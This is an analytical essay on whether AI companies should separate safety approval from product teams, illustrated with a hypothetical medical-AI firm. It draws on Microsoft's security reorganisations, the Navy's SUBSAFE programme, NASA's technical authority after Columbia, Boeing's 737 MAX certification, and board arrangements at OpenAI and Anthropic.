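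*Exploration, Exploitation, Ambidexterity, and Firm Performance* (Mathias, 2014) found that across 117 studies of more than 21,000 firms, ambidexterity, which combines exploration and exploitation, had weaker effects on performance than a focus on either one. This is some evidence against asking the same engineers to do both, although a firm could combine them by assigning them to different people.

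### Microsoft's central group

Microsoft has tried both arrangements for software security, a problem close to safety. In 2002 its co-founder Bill Gates told all staff to put fixing security problems ahead of adding features when the two conflicted. The company made a central group, Trustworthy Computing, responsible for carrying this out. By 2012, according to the group's head, Scott Charney, Microsoft had security specialists and practices throughout the company.

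In September 2014 Microsoft closed Trustworthy Computing as a stand-alone unit and moved most of it into the cloud division. Scott Charney, who led the unit, wrote in Microsoft's *Looking Forward* (2014) that the old security processes suited boxed software that shipped every three years, but cloud teams now released changes much faster and tested them on live systems. He argued that central tools and oversight were still necessary but no longer enough, and that closer contact with the engineers would speed up decisions. His reasoning is nearly the same as the argument for embedded assurance. He also wrote that he had designed the changes himself and that they did not mean the company had lost focus.

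The break-up was only partial, because Charney's team kept company-wide responsibility for the Security Development Lifecycle, Microsoft's standard process for building secure software. SecurityWeek reported that most of the staff moved to the cloud division or the legal department, while some were among 2,100 employees Microsoft had just laid off.

### The stolen key

In May and June 2023, hackers broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and outside experts. The board linked the hackers to China.

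When someone logs in to Microsoft's email, the system issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key. The hackers had somehow obtained a 2016 key for consumer accounts, which Microsoft had meant to retire in March 2021, and used it to forge tokens. Because of a separate flaw, the email system for businesses and governments accepted those tokens too, so the hackers could open essentially any account on the service. Penhallow runs a similar risk with its base model, since a fault that starts in the consumer product could reach the hospitals and the ministry.

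The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had stopped replacing old keys by hand in 2021, after a large outage, and had not made an automatic replacement system a priority. It also failed to notice the break-in, which the State Department detected with an alert its own staff had written. The Board quoted Gates's memo, said that Microsoft had drifted from it, and suggested holding back new features until security improved so that feature work and security work would not compete for resources.

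These findings fit the worry that product work crowds out assurance. Customers notice an outage at once, but an old key causes no trouble until someone steals it. The people who stopped replacing the keys presumably knew the system well, and they still made the mistake. The Board also found that Microsoft's systems used different code to check tokens, which made it harder to check them correctly. It recommended common code across services, which suggests that some assurance work should be done centrally.

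### Did the break-up cause the lapses?

Breaking up its central group may have made Microsoft's security worse, but the dates don't establish that it did. Seven years passed between the break-up and the decision to stop replacing keys, and in that time Microsoft's growing cloud business made it a more valuable target. The Board blamed particular decisions and priorities, and didn't mention the 2014 reorganisation in its findings on culture.

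Part of the problem predated the break-up. The Board criticised Microsoft for not doing enough to rework its login systems after attacks in 2009 and 2011, which security researchers link to the same hackers. Other large cloud providers had responded to that threat. Trustworthy Computing was still a central group for the first few years after these attacks, but that was evidently not enough to get the work done.

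A proper test would compare Microsoft with an otherwise identical company that had kept the group. The closest available comparison is with other cloud providers, which had security controls that Microsoft lacked, but the Board described their technology and not how they organised their security staff. A strong central group might have insisted on replacing the old key in 2021.

### Security chiefs in the product groups

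Microsoft began its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023 and expanded it after the Board's report. In May 2024 it announced that it would put deputy chief information security officers in its product teams and tie part of senior leaders' pay to progress on security, SecurityWeek reported. It later named 13 deputies. They work in the product groups but report to the company's central security chief, according to GeekWire. Microsoft thus moved security leaders closer to the engineers while keeping their chain of command separate.

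*Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*, an article on the technology site Thurrott, disputes Microsoft's description of its Secure Future Initiative (SFI) as the largest cybersecurity engineering effort in history. It argues that Microsoft had to halt development of its core software for Trustworthy Computing but did not do so for SFI. If that is right, the new security work has had to compete with new features for engineers from the start.

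The published results of Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative (SFI) mostly cover effort and coverage. In April 2025, Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) put the work so far at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months. The initiative then had 28 objectives, according to Campus Technology's *Microsoft Announces Security Advancements* (2025). Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) said three objectives had reached their target, three were nearly complete and twelve had made significant progress. If the total was still 28, the other ten were further behind.

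Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) adds that phishing-resistant logins now protect 99.97% of user-device pairs, that the company has removed 1.4 million unused apps, and that more than 99% of full-time employees have completed mandatory training that covers security. Some of these measures should make a break-in harder, but the figures don't show whether fewer hackers succeed or whether a team would now delay a launch to replace an old key. Microsoft also compiled the figures itself, and part of its senior leaders' pay depends on the progress these figures describe.

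## The case for an independent approver inside the company

Microsoft's deputy security chiefs sit with product engineers but report to someone else. An independent approver can also refuse a release. Penhallow's engineers would stay in their mixed teams, and a small medical safety board outside their chain of command would decide whether each new version of the dosing aid could go to hospitals. The people who know the product best would keep building safety into it, but they could no longer ignore a doubt because a launch was due.

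The US Navy and NASA both adopted versions of independent approval after fatal accidents. The Navy's has lasted six decades, while NASA has rebuilt its own more than once.

### The inspection that could not delay the ship

On 10 April 1963 the submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive with 129 people aboard. In *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, Sullivan (2003) told Congress that the Navy thinks a pipe joint probably gave way and flooded the engine room, and that salt water then shorted the electrics and shut down the reactor. Ice seems to have blocked the air pipes that should have emptied the ballast tanks.

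The submarine *Thresher* had about 3,000 brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During her last overhaul, inspectors tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on the condition that the tests did not delay the ship. Fourteen per cent of those tested were substandard, which implies more than 400 bad joints overall. The schedule limited how far the inspectors could pursue the problem.

Two months later the Navy created SUBSAFE, its submarine safety programme. SUBSAFE covers only what keeps water out of a submarine and what brings the submarine back up if water gets in. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. The Department of War Inspector General (2026) describes the programme's purpose the same way, and a new submarine still needs a SUBSAFE certificate before it can enter service.

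### Who can say no to a submarine

SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, divides responsibility among three parts of the Navy's headquarters. Programme managers build and overhaul the submarines and answer for cost and schedule as well as safety. A technical authority, made up of experts with formal warrants for their subjects, sets the safety requirements and decides whether to allow exceptions. A safety and quality assurance office audits everyone who does the work, including contractors.

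Certification depends on what the Navy calls objective quality evidence. Workers sign records such as weld forms and pressure-test results as they go, and independent reviewers check the records. Even a perfect weld does not count without a record. Auditors then examine a sample of the records and the installed equipment.

When the evidence is complete, the programme manager presents it to a senior certifying officer. The technical authority and the safety office must both be present and agree. According to Sullivan, any participant can stop the process until the parties resolve the problem. If the submarine passes, it goes through sea trials and a second review before the Navy lets it operate without restrictions.

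Later repairs can undo all this, so the Navy also controls what it calls re-entry. Anyone who opens a certified system has to record the work, sign for it and show that the system meets the requirements again. Penhallow could use this rule almost unchanged. The dosing aid depends on the base model, so when the chatbot team retrained that model to give shorter answers, the dosing aid would lose its certificate until the medical board had seen new evidence. The chatbot team could still release the new model to the public.

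The approvers are less independent than the three-way split suggests. The safety office is independent of the programme manager, but it belongs to the Navy's undersea warfare directorate, which also has an interest in getting submarines to sea. The head of that directorate signs the certificates for submarines coming out of a major overhaul.

All this checking is expensive. Duryea defends the cost in *U.S. Navy's Submarine Safety Culture*, arguing that schedule pressure is great and that "an honest mistake can kill you just as dead as malpractice".

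### How much credit SUBSAFE deserves

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost sixteen submarines to causes other than combat, or one every three years. In the forty years from then until Sullivan's testimony it lost one, USS *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard. *Scorpion* had no SUBSAFE certificate, and no certified submarine sank in that period. Sullivan says the evidence suggests that *Scorpion* sank from a cause SUBSAFE would not have addressed.

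At the old rate, those forty years would have brought about thirteen losses, so luck is not a plausible explanation for there being only one. The old rate exaggerates the improvement, though, because it includes primitive early submarines and the crowded fleets of the Second World War. Losses had already slowed before SUBSAFE existed. Between the end of that war and the *Thresher* disaster, only *Cochino* (1949) and *Stickleback* (1958) sank. Counting *Thresher*, that is about one loss every six years, which would predict six or seven in the next forty. One is still much better than that, but designs, navigation and training also improved over the period, and nobody can separate their effects from those of the approval process.

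The separate safety office deserves only part of the credit for SUBSAFE's safety record, because the Navy did not create it until 1985. For its first 22 years, SUBSAFE had requirements, certificates and shipyard audits but no independent office to run them, and no certified submarine sank then either. But compliance was slipping by the end of that period. The new office's audits found discrepancies, and a group of senior reviewers found that past success had made people complacent and that they had begun to treat standards as goals rather than requirements. The office may well have prevented a later accident.

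The Navy's reactor programme is a difficult case for the view that a separate approver is essential. NASA (2003) studied it and found that safety was so much a part of everyone's work that a safety office "per se is unnecessary". By then the programme had logged more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. But a critical decision there needs the agreement of all the relevant technical managers as well as the programme manager, so any of them can block it. The Navy also combines management and safety roles in one person in its nuclear weapons programme. Wolfe (2019), a vice admiral, told the Senate that he was its programme manager, technical authority and safety lead.

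Unlike Penhallow, each of these programmes has a single mission. Sullivan attributes the submarine Navy's uniform training and standards to its sole mission of building and operating nuclear submarines. Its staff do not also work on a consumer product with weekly releases.

### NASA before *Columbia*

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had hit the wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blamed NASA's organisation as much as the foam.

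On paper, NASA already had an independent approver. Its headquarters safety office signed the certificate of flight readiness before each launch. But the shuttle programme controlled the schedule, the budget, the technical requirements and the waivers from them. Of the shuttle's 4,222 components in the most critical category, where a failure would destroy the vehicle and kill the crew, 3,233 had waivers. Programmes also "bought" safety services from NASA's centres, so safety engineers' jobs depended on the managers they were checking.

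A presidential commission had already asked NASA for a safety office with direct authority and its own staff after the *Challenger* accident in 1986. NASA created an office but did not give it direct authority, and safety work across the agency still depended on other people's budgets. Government auditors criticised this funding arrangement again in 1990, but NASA did not change it.

In a report dated six weeks before *Columbia* was lost, NASA (2002) listed the strengths of the Navy's submarine programme, including very few waivers and a separate organisation to verify compliance.

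Stephen Turcotte, a member of the investigation board, said "the programme should not be deciding its own margins" (Warwick, Flight International). The board recommended a technical authority that would own the requirements, be the only body that could grant waivers, decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

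The board had one comparison of failure rates with and without an independent approver. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit research centre, verifies that US Air Force rockets are ready for launch. The board put the failure rate for those launches at 2.9%, against 14.6% for commercial launches. The figures trace to a briefing at an Aerospace Corporation forum, and military and commercial launches differ in many other ways, such as how much the customer will pay for reliability.

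### What NASA built and then altered

NASA at first copied the Navy quite closely. Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005) reports that the agency gave its chief engineer an independent role in approving shuttle launches, with separate management and funding. The chief engineer delegated authority to individual experts, called warrant holders as in the Navy, and headquarters paid for their work. On questions of human safety, a warrant holder had the same authority as a programme manager.

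This arrangement lasted little more than a year. Michael Griffin became head of NASA in 2005, and by 2006 the agency was abolishing the warrant holders and moving their authority into the engineering departments of its centres. Programme managers still could not change the safety requirements, and the engineers still reported up to Griffin through their own chain of command. But the approvers now included the technical experts who did the projects' engineering, which probably gave them better information but less distance from the projects. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* present the revised system, with separate authorities for engineering, safety and health, as carrying out the investigation board's recommendation.

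An early test was the shuttle flight STS-121 in July 2006. Programme managers decided to launch, but engineering and safety officials appealed because they were worried that foam might come off another part of the fuel tank. The two sides could not agree, so the decision went to Griffin. He let the shuttle fly, and the crew came home safely. In his account, published by NASA (2013), Griffin says the process worked well.

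NASA's process clearly worked better in one respect than it had during *Columbia*'s last flight. Worried engineers had sent emails then that never reached the managers in charge of the mission, whereas the later objection reached the top of the agency. But unlike the Navy's approvers, who can stop the process themselves, NASA's could only appeal to someone who also wanted the shuttle to fly.

NASA later reviewed whether the system still met the investigation board's intent. According to NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018), the review team first recommended narrowing the scope of formal technical authority. After hearing comments from across the agency, senior managers kept the existing scope and the independent funding, and agreed to clarify the route for dissenting opinions.

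### Independence within an AI lab

*What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) proposed something similar for AI developers. Caputo, a legal researcher at Oxford, modeled the proposal on US agencies that Congress has shielded from the president. The Federal Reserve, for example, which sets interest rates, funds itself with the interest on its securities. Its governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president can dismiss them only for good cause. A president who wants an economic boom before an election therefore can't easily pressure the governors by threatening their jobs or the Fed's budget.

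Caputo compared this with OpenAI's arrangements at the time, which the company has since changed. A Preparedness team tested new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks. It reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to pass a case to OpenAI's leaders and board and could recommend precautions. The leaders then chose what to do, and the board could overrule them.

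The chief executive appointed the advisory group's chair and members after consulting the board. Membership rotated every year, and the company's published framework did not protect members from dismissal. If the Preparedness team saw a danger and the group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing. The board was supposed to keep a check on the chief executive, but it relied on the team and the group for its information, which meant relying on people the chief executive had picked.

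Caputo suggested three changes, which could be applied to Penhallow. If the directors had to ratify appointments to the medical safety board, the chief executive could not fill it with agreeable people just before a difficult release. Protection from removal without good cause would stop the chief executive from sacking a member who had just refused a release, though much would depend on who decided what counted as good cause. A fund that did not depend on the company's growth would let members refuse a release without risking their salaries. Such a fund goes further than IEEE's definition, which only stops developers from controlling the checking budget.

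| Arrangement | Who pays the checkers | What happens when they object |
|---|---|---|
| SUBSAFE | The Navy, separately from the programme manager | Certification stops until the parties resolve the issue |
| NASA before 2003 | Largely the programmes that they check | The programme can grant itself a waiver |
| NASA since 2006 | The agency, independently of the programmes | The objection goes up the hierarchy, if necessary to the head of NASA |
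| OpenAI in 2024 | The company, with no protected fund | The company's leaders decide, and the board can overrule them |
| Caputo's proposal | A fund that does not depend on the company's growth | As in 2024, but the chief executive cannot easily replace the objectors |

The proposal would therefore protect the advisers without giving them a veto. Caputo accepts that even this would slow the company down and divert resources from useful products, and thinks governments would still have to regulate AI companies.

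### Internal audit

In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), Jonas Schuett, who studies the governance of AI companies, instead proposes adapting a common way of dividing responsibility for risk in banks and other large firms. The managers who build and run a product are the first line, and they own its risks. Specialists in risk, compliance and safety are the second line, and they advise and challenge the managers. Internal auditors are the third line, and they check whether the other two are doing their jobs and report to the board of directors rather than the chief executive.

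Schuett argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) that internal auditors could find safety practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and offer whistleblowers someone to talk to. At Penhallow, an internal auditor might discover that the dosing team had tested the model only on adults, or that the medical board had approved each of the last six releases within an hour of receiving the paperwork.

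An internal auditor would make a bad approver. Auditors who approved a release would later have to audit their own decision, so the profession keeps them out of management decisions. The internal audit model works best as a check on an existing approver. It also leaves the second line, where most AI safety staff would sit, under the chief executive.

### What the law asks for

The European Union and California now both have rules on who inside an AI company is responsible for risk. The EU's are in its code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies to the most advanced models and is structured much like Schuett's three lines. Signatories assign oversight of severe risks to a board committee or another independent body, and they make someone such as a head of internal audit responsible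 for assuring that body that the company's precautions are adequate. They also put a senior executive in charge of supporting and monitoring how these risks are managed. That executive may not also run core business such as research or product development, so Penhallow could not make its head of products its chief risk officer as well.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is less specific about structure. Large developers of the most advanced models must publish and follow a safety framework that describes the internal governance practices for ensuring the company carries it out. They must also give safety staff an anonymous channel for reporting catastrophic dangers, and share those reports with directors at least every quarter.

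A company could meet both sets of rules without giving anyone below the board the power to stop a release. The rules do make it harder for a chief executive to say later that nobody was responsible, and the Californian channel gives directors a source of information that the chief executive does not control. Penhallow would still have to decide for itself whether its medical board could stop a release.

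### Boards that can overrule the chief executive

An approver inside a company gets its power from the board, so it matters whether the board can stand up to the chief executive, as events at OpenAI showed in November 2023. A non-profit board controlled the company and had a duty to the non-profit's mission, not to investors. On 17 November the directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its biggest investor. Within days Altman returned as chief executive, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

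The directors had all the legal power they needed, but they could not run an AI company without its staff. Staff pressure could also undermine a safety board. If Penhallow's medical board refused a release and half the engineers threatened to resign, the directors might well find a reason to replace the board's members.

The OpenAI board also used its most drastic power when it fired Altman, a popular chief executive. Refusing to release one product is a much smaller step, and employees may tolerate it more readily. OpenAI has since given a committee that narrower power. It created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member, and that September made it an independent board committee, without Altman, that can delay a release. Caputo was unimpressed by independence at board level alone, because the directors still depend on what the teams below tell them.

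The committee's powers became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI converted its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. OpenAI first had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Under the terms that Delaware's attorney general announced, the committee stays with the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and can halt a release even if the company's own rules would allow it. On safety questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not the interests of shareholders. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but is only an observer on the company's board.

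State officials now have an interest in whether OpenAI respects these terms. The 2023 board could not count on that interest, and employees cannot pressure an attorney general by threatening to resign. But when the terms took effect, most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, and much of the Foundation's wealth was in OpenAI shares.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, put its safeguard one level higher, in the Long-Term Benefit Trust. When Caputo wrote, the Trust was still gaining power in stages, and its members had no financial interest in the company. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026) that the Trust now elects a majority of the board and that its trustees may not directly hold company stock. The seven co-founders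 control almost everything else through a single share with 50.1% of the vote. They lose that control once fewer than three of them have remained in their holding company for 90 days. The Trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

Public investors could therefore do very little to force a release that Anthropic's board thought unsafe, but the Trust doesn't review releases. To stop one, trustees would have to find out about it, persuade or replace the directors they had chosen, and hope that those directors or their replacements acted in time. That might work against a chief executive who behaved recklessly for years, but it is much too slow for a single doubtful release. And if the founders wanted to take the risk, the Trust would face the people with the most votes and probably the most loyalty among the staff, which is roughly what OpenAI's board faced in 2023.

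### Approving what the builders show

An approver can have money, job security and a veto and still make bad decisions, because it knows less than the builders. The *Columbia* investigators thought that NASA's safety staff could either rubber-stamp the programme's analysis or argue in a meeting where "the other side almost always has more information". This may help explain why safety staff were silent during *Columbia*'s last flight.

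Engineers assessing the foam strike on that flight asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit, but programme managers refused. The engineers then had to show that the wing was dangerously damaged without the pictures that could have shown it. An approver who can refuse a launch but can't order a test may end up in the same position. SUBSAFE instead requires builders to produce the evidence before they get a certificate.

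NASA ran into the information problem again with Starliner, a capsule that Boeing built to carry astronauts. In June 2024, several thrusters failed as it approached the International Space Station with two people aboard, and the crew briefly could not fully control it. According to NASASpaceflight's (2026) summary of the investigation, NASA had chosen a "limited-touch" approach to overseeing Boeing and ended up without enough knowledge of the capsule's systems to certify it for human flight. NASA still accepted the capsule for the test flight and launched the crew.

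NASA still had its technical authorities at this point, but it badly wanted a second company that could fly astronauts, and it admits that this goal influenced engineering decisions. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* describes people berating safety engineers on muted microphones and dissenting views going unheard. A separate chain of command gave these engineers the right to object but didn't ensure that anyone considered their objections.

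The panel that advises NASA on safety said in its 2025 annual report that a technical authority needs independence from cost and schedule, the same standards for every programme, enough resources, and continued support from leaders (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems*, 2026). The panel was particularly worried about resources because experienced staff were leaving. Sullivan had the same concern about the Navy in 2003. The organisation behind SUBSAFE had hired more than 1,000 engineers since 1998, but departures had reduced the net gain to 300.

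AI companies could give an internal approver better information than NASA had about Starliner. *Frontier AI Auditing* grades outside audits by how much the auditor must rely on what the company says. Auditors at the top level could rule out serious deception, but the two highest levels are not yet feasible for outsiders, partly because companies need to protect their secrets. Penhallow's medical board would face fewer such obstacles. The company could let it read the training records, run its own tests on the model and question any engineer without a lawyer present.

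To use that access well, the board would need people who understand the model as well as its builders do, and they would learn most by working alongside those builders. But the *Columbia* investigators worried that quality inspectors at the Kennedy Space Center, who worked inside the department that prepared the shuttles, could become too "familiar" with the programme to judge it properly.

The Navy deals with this partly through paperwork. A reviewer who never met the welder can compare the weld record with a written standard. Penhallow's engineers could give their board records of everything they did, but nobody has yet written a standard for how many test patients, and of what kinds, would show that a general AI model is safe to recommend doses. The board would have to set that standard itself, and the people best qualified to help would be the engineers whose work it would judge.

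## The view that shared incentives defeat separation

Even if Penhallow's medical safety board had a veto, a protected budget and members who understood the model, those members might still own Penhallow shares. They would then lose money each time they delayed a product that hospitals wanted to buy. Sceptics of separation think this incentive affects decisions more than the company's structure does, so they expect separate units, careful product teams and independent approvers all to release too much.

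### Paying for what the company can count

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines what happens when an employer wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. Its first example is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics of this practice prefer a flat salary because they expect teachers to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and clear writing. Similarly, a factory that pays by the piece may get more pieces of lower quality.

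In the model, a worker decides how much effort to put into each task. The employer cannot see the effort, only an imperfect measure of each task's results, and pays a base wage plus a bonus tied to each measure. The simplest version assumes that an hour of work is equally tiring on any task. The worker therefore shifts time to whichever task pays best, and works on several tasks only if a little more effort would earn the same on each.

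Suppose a Penhallow engineer works 40 hours a week and splits them evenly between shipping features and looking for dangerous doses. The company pays a bonus of $20 for each hour's worth of features, or $400 a week. It pays nothing extra for the search, because nobody can tell a thorough search from a lazy one. Moving five hours from searching to shipping raises the bonus to $500, and the engineer can keep moving hours until none are left for searching. Most engineers would stop well before that, because they don't want to poison anyone, but the bonus still rewards them for searching less every week. On a flat salary, the engineer gains nothing by moving the hours and might as well split them as the company asks.

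Penhallow could also pay a bonus for searching, perhaps for each fault found. But the number of faults found depends a lot on luck, and people dislike risky pay, so the company would have to pay them more to accept it. In the model, this extra pay is ½*r*α²σ², where *r* is the worker's dislike of risk, α is the bonus rate and σ² is the variance of the error in the measure, so doubling the bonus rate quadruples the extra pay.

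The bonus for searching also has to keep up with the bonus for shipping, or the engineer will stop searching. A company that measures one task badly therefore has reason to pay smaller bonuses for the other, even if it can measure the other perfectly. In some cases the best contract is a flat wage, which helps explain why large bonuses are less common than simpler economic theories predict.

### Splitting the tasks

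The other solution is to give the tasks to different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom imagine dividing many small tasks between two identical workers, and ask which division leaves the employer and the workers best off overall. They find that the workers shouldn't share responsibility for any task, because both would then bear the risk of its being measured badly. One worker should take all the tasks that are easy to measure, and the other all those that are hard to measure. The first worker should get bigger bonuses and work harder.

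Penhallow would pay some engineers a bonus for shipping features and others a nearly flat salary for finding dangerous doses. This is a different split from the one that advocates of a separate unit want. The model separates building from checking in both products, because Penhallow can count the dosing aid's features about as easily as the chatbot's. A medical division that paid the same engineers a bonus for shipping and nothing for checking would still have the original problem.

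Holmstrom and Milgrom admit that employers can't always separate output from quality, and that their model "caricatures the problem of how jobs are constructed". Advocates of embedded assurance would say that the dosing aid is such a case, because it has no separate safety task to give to someone else. Under the model, engineers responsible for both output and quality should get a small bonus or none.

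Employers can also use rules instead of bonuses. In the model, the harder a job is to measure, the more an employer gains by restricting whatever competes with it for the worker's time. Holmstrom and Milgrom see the rigid rules of bureaucracies partly as a sensible response to poor measurement. This could explain why the Navy insists on signed weld records, since it can't easily measure how careful a welder is.

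### A reviewer who owns shares

The employer in this model wants the careful work done and only has trouble motivating people to do it. If that were Penhallow's only problem, it could pay its reviewers in shares. They would then care about safety even though nobody could measure their work, because the shares would fall if the dosing aid killed patients. But a share price reflects only the harm that the company has to pay for.

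In an invented example, Penhallow has a new version of the dosing aid ready, and waiting for one more study would cost it $50 million. Releasing now carries a 1% chance of a disaster that does $10 billion of harm, and the study would remove that risk. Penhallow would pay for only a tenth of the harm, perhaps because the company is worth only $1 billion.

| Who bears the cost | Expected cost of releasing now | Cost of waiting |
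|---|---|---|
| Everyone, including Penhallow | $100 million | $50 million |
| Penhallow's shareholders | $10 million | $50 million |
| A reviewer who owns 0.01% of the shares | $1,000 | $5,000 |

Penhallow ought to wait, because the expected harm is twice the cost of the study. But if it releases now, its shareholders gain $40 million and the reviewer gains $4,000. With these figures, waiting is better overall if the chance of disaster is above 0.5%, but better for shareholders only if the chance is above 5%. A reviewer who thought like a shareholder would therefore approve any release with a chance of disaster between 0.5% and 5%.

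Moving the reviewer to a subsidiary, protecting the reviewer's budget or granting the reviewer a veto would not change these sums as long as the reviewer kept the shares. Penhallow could remove the conflict by paying the reviewer a salary and banning share ownership. The law could reduce the conflict by making the company responsible for more of the harm, though Penhallow would need insurance to pay more than the company is worth. In this example, shareholders would prefer to wait once they had to bear more than half of the harm.

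Few people would risk a disaster for $4,000, and a reviewer might also fear prosecution. The greater pressure probably comes from managers who control promotions and from colleagues who own more shares. Such colleagues can be powerful. In 2023, OpenAI's staff made its directors reinstate the chief executive they had fired.

A flat salary also creates a bias. The reviewer may refuse too often, because people will blame them for a disaster but won't thank them for a release that goes well. If the chance of disaster were only 0.1%, the expected harm would be $10 million, and insisting on the study would waste $40 million. These figures also count Penhallow's lost sales as a loss to everyone. Waiting would cost less than they suggest if hospitals bought a rival's product in the meantime, and could cost more if patients went without a useful tool.

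### Certifying your employer's aircraft

Boeing has had employees in this position for decades. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft before airlines can use it. The FAA has limited staff, so for more than 50 years it has let qualified people in the industry do some of the checking on its behalf. It used to appoint engineers individually, and each had a contact at the FAA. Some worked for the manufacturers and others were independent consultants. In 2005 it created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which it delegates the work to a company, which can choose the people who do it.

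Boeing eventually had about 1,500 of these representatives. They acted for the FAA, but Boeing paid and supervised them, and Boeing managers and advisers stood between them and the FAA's experts. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how this arrangement worked in practice. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

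The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had one staff member for every 33 representatives, and only 24 of its roughly 45 staff were engineers. It also delegated more work to Boeing as the project went on, from 28 of the 87 certification tasks in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the aircraft.

In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. Boeing had known of a related danger for years. In a simulator, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS came on unexpectedly, and had found the result catastrophic. Several of the representatives knew about this test, but none told the FAA, because no rule specifically required it. In 2016 another representative asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS kept coming on. Boeing decided that repeated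 activation broke no real requirement and made minor adjustments, and the FAA never heard about the question.

Boeing surveyed its representatives that November. Of the more than 520 who took part, 39% reported undue pressure, most of them more than once, and 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. Respondents attributed the pressure to heavy workloads, schedules, and the confusion of working for the FAA and Boeing at once. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, pointed out to Congress that 97% understood how to report pressure.

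The 39% figure is imprecise. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes it in one place as the share who had experienced undue pressure and in another as the share who had "perceived potential" pressure. About two-thirds of the representatives did not take part, and they may have been under more or less pressure than those who did. Even so, the results show that many of the people checking the aircraft felt pressure from the company that paid them.

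Shared incentives also shaped decisions in the factory. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 plant, warned its general manager that exhausted workers were skipping established procedures to keep up, and recommended stopping the production line. Pierson later testified that when he said the military would stop in such circumstances, the general manager replied that the military "is not a profit-making organization". Boeing did not stop the line. The Seattle Times reported that when other staff suggested a pause, managers said it would hurt suppliers, airlines and the company's share price. The committee found no evidence that these production problems contributed to either crash.

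### How much was the pay to blame?

Shared pay can't explain everything that went wrong with the 737 MAX. One engineer who had worked at Boeing under both systems told The Seattle Times that representatives used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that this check had disappeared. Under the older system, this engineer evidently had a reason to side with the FAA despite working for the manufacturer. If the engineer is right, it matters who can end a checker's appointment as well as who pays the checker. This is only one person's recollection, but it suggests that structure can do some good even when the company pays the checkers.

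The representatives also had no duty to report concerns beyond the written requirements, and no easy way to do so. Penhallow could fix both faults without changing anyone's pay. In some cases FAA managers, whom Boeing did not pay, also overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour.

Between 2010 and 2018, US airlines had one passenger death, while the FAA delegated much of aircraft certification to manufacturers. Little of that record can be credited to delegation, because it also reflects older designs, good maintenance and well-trained pilots. But it does show that flying can be very safe when the people checking the aircraft work for the manufacturer. The committee thinks this success made both Boeing and the FAA complacent.

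### Ten years of trying to protect the checkers

Regulators had been trying to make the representatives more independent since before the crashes. In a settlement that took effect in January 2016, Boeing paid $12 million and agreed that the two people in charge of its certification unit would not advocate for the company. In August 2020 the FAA proposed new fines, alleging that Boeing had made members of the unit answerable to managers who should have had no say in their inspections (Anchorage Daily News, 2020). The FAA also alleged that Boeing managers had harassed people to make them inspect faster and threatened to replace them, according to Insurance Journal's *Boeing Facing $1.25M Fine by FAA for Undue Pressure on Safety Oversight* (2020). When one manager in the unit reported undue pressure, Boeing allegedly refused that manager a promotion interview.

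Boeing then reorganised the unit and moved it under its chief safety officer. Congress ordered an outside review, and a panel of experts spent a year reading more than 4,000 pages of documents and conducting more than 250 interviews. In its February 2024 report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, the panel concluded that the new structure made interference and retaliation harder, but that Boeing could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that decide who gets furloughed.

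Some members of the unit said their bosses had treated them differently, or had changed their assignments without being asked, after they raised concerns about interference. Others had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones, so the reorganisation had happened only "on paper". The company supervisor with authority over an engineer's pay and career also took part in the yearly audit of that engineer's work for the FAA. Boeing had no figures on whether the changes were working when the panel asked for them.

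Some of the faults were the FAA's. FAA staff described cases in which their managers made agreements with Boeing that overruled decisions by the unit's members and the FAA's oversight team, without consulting either.

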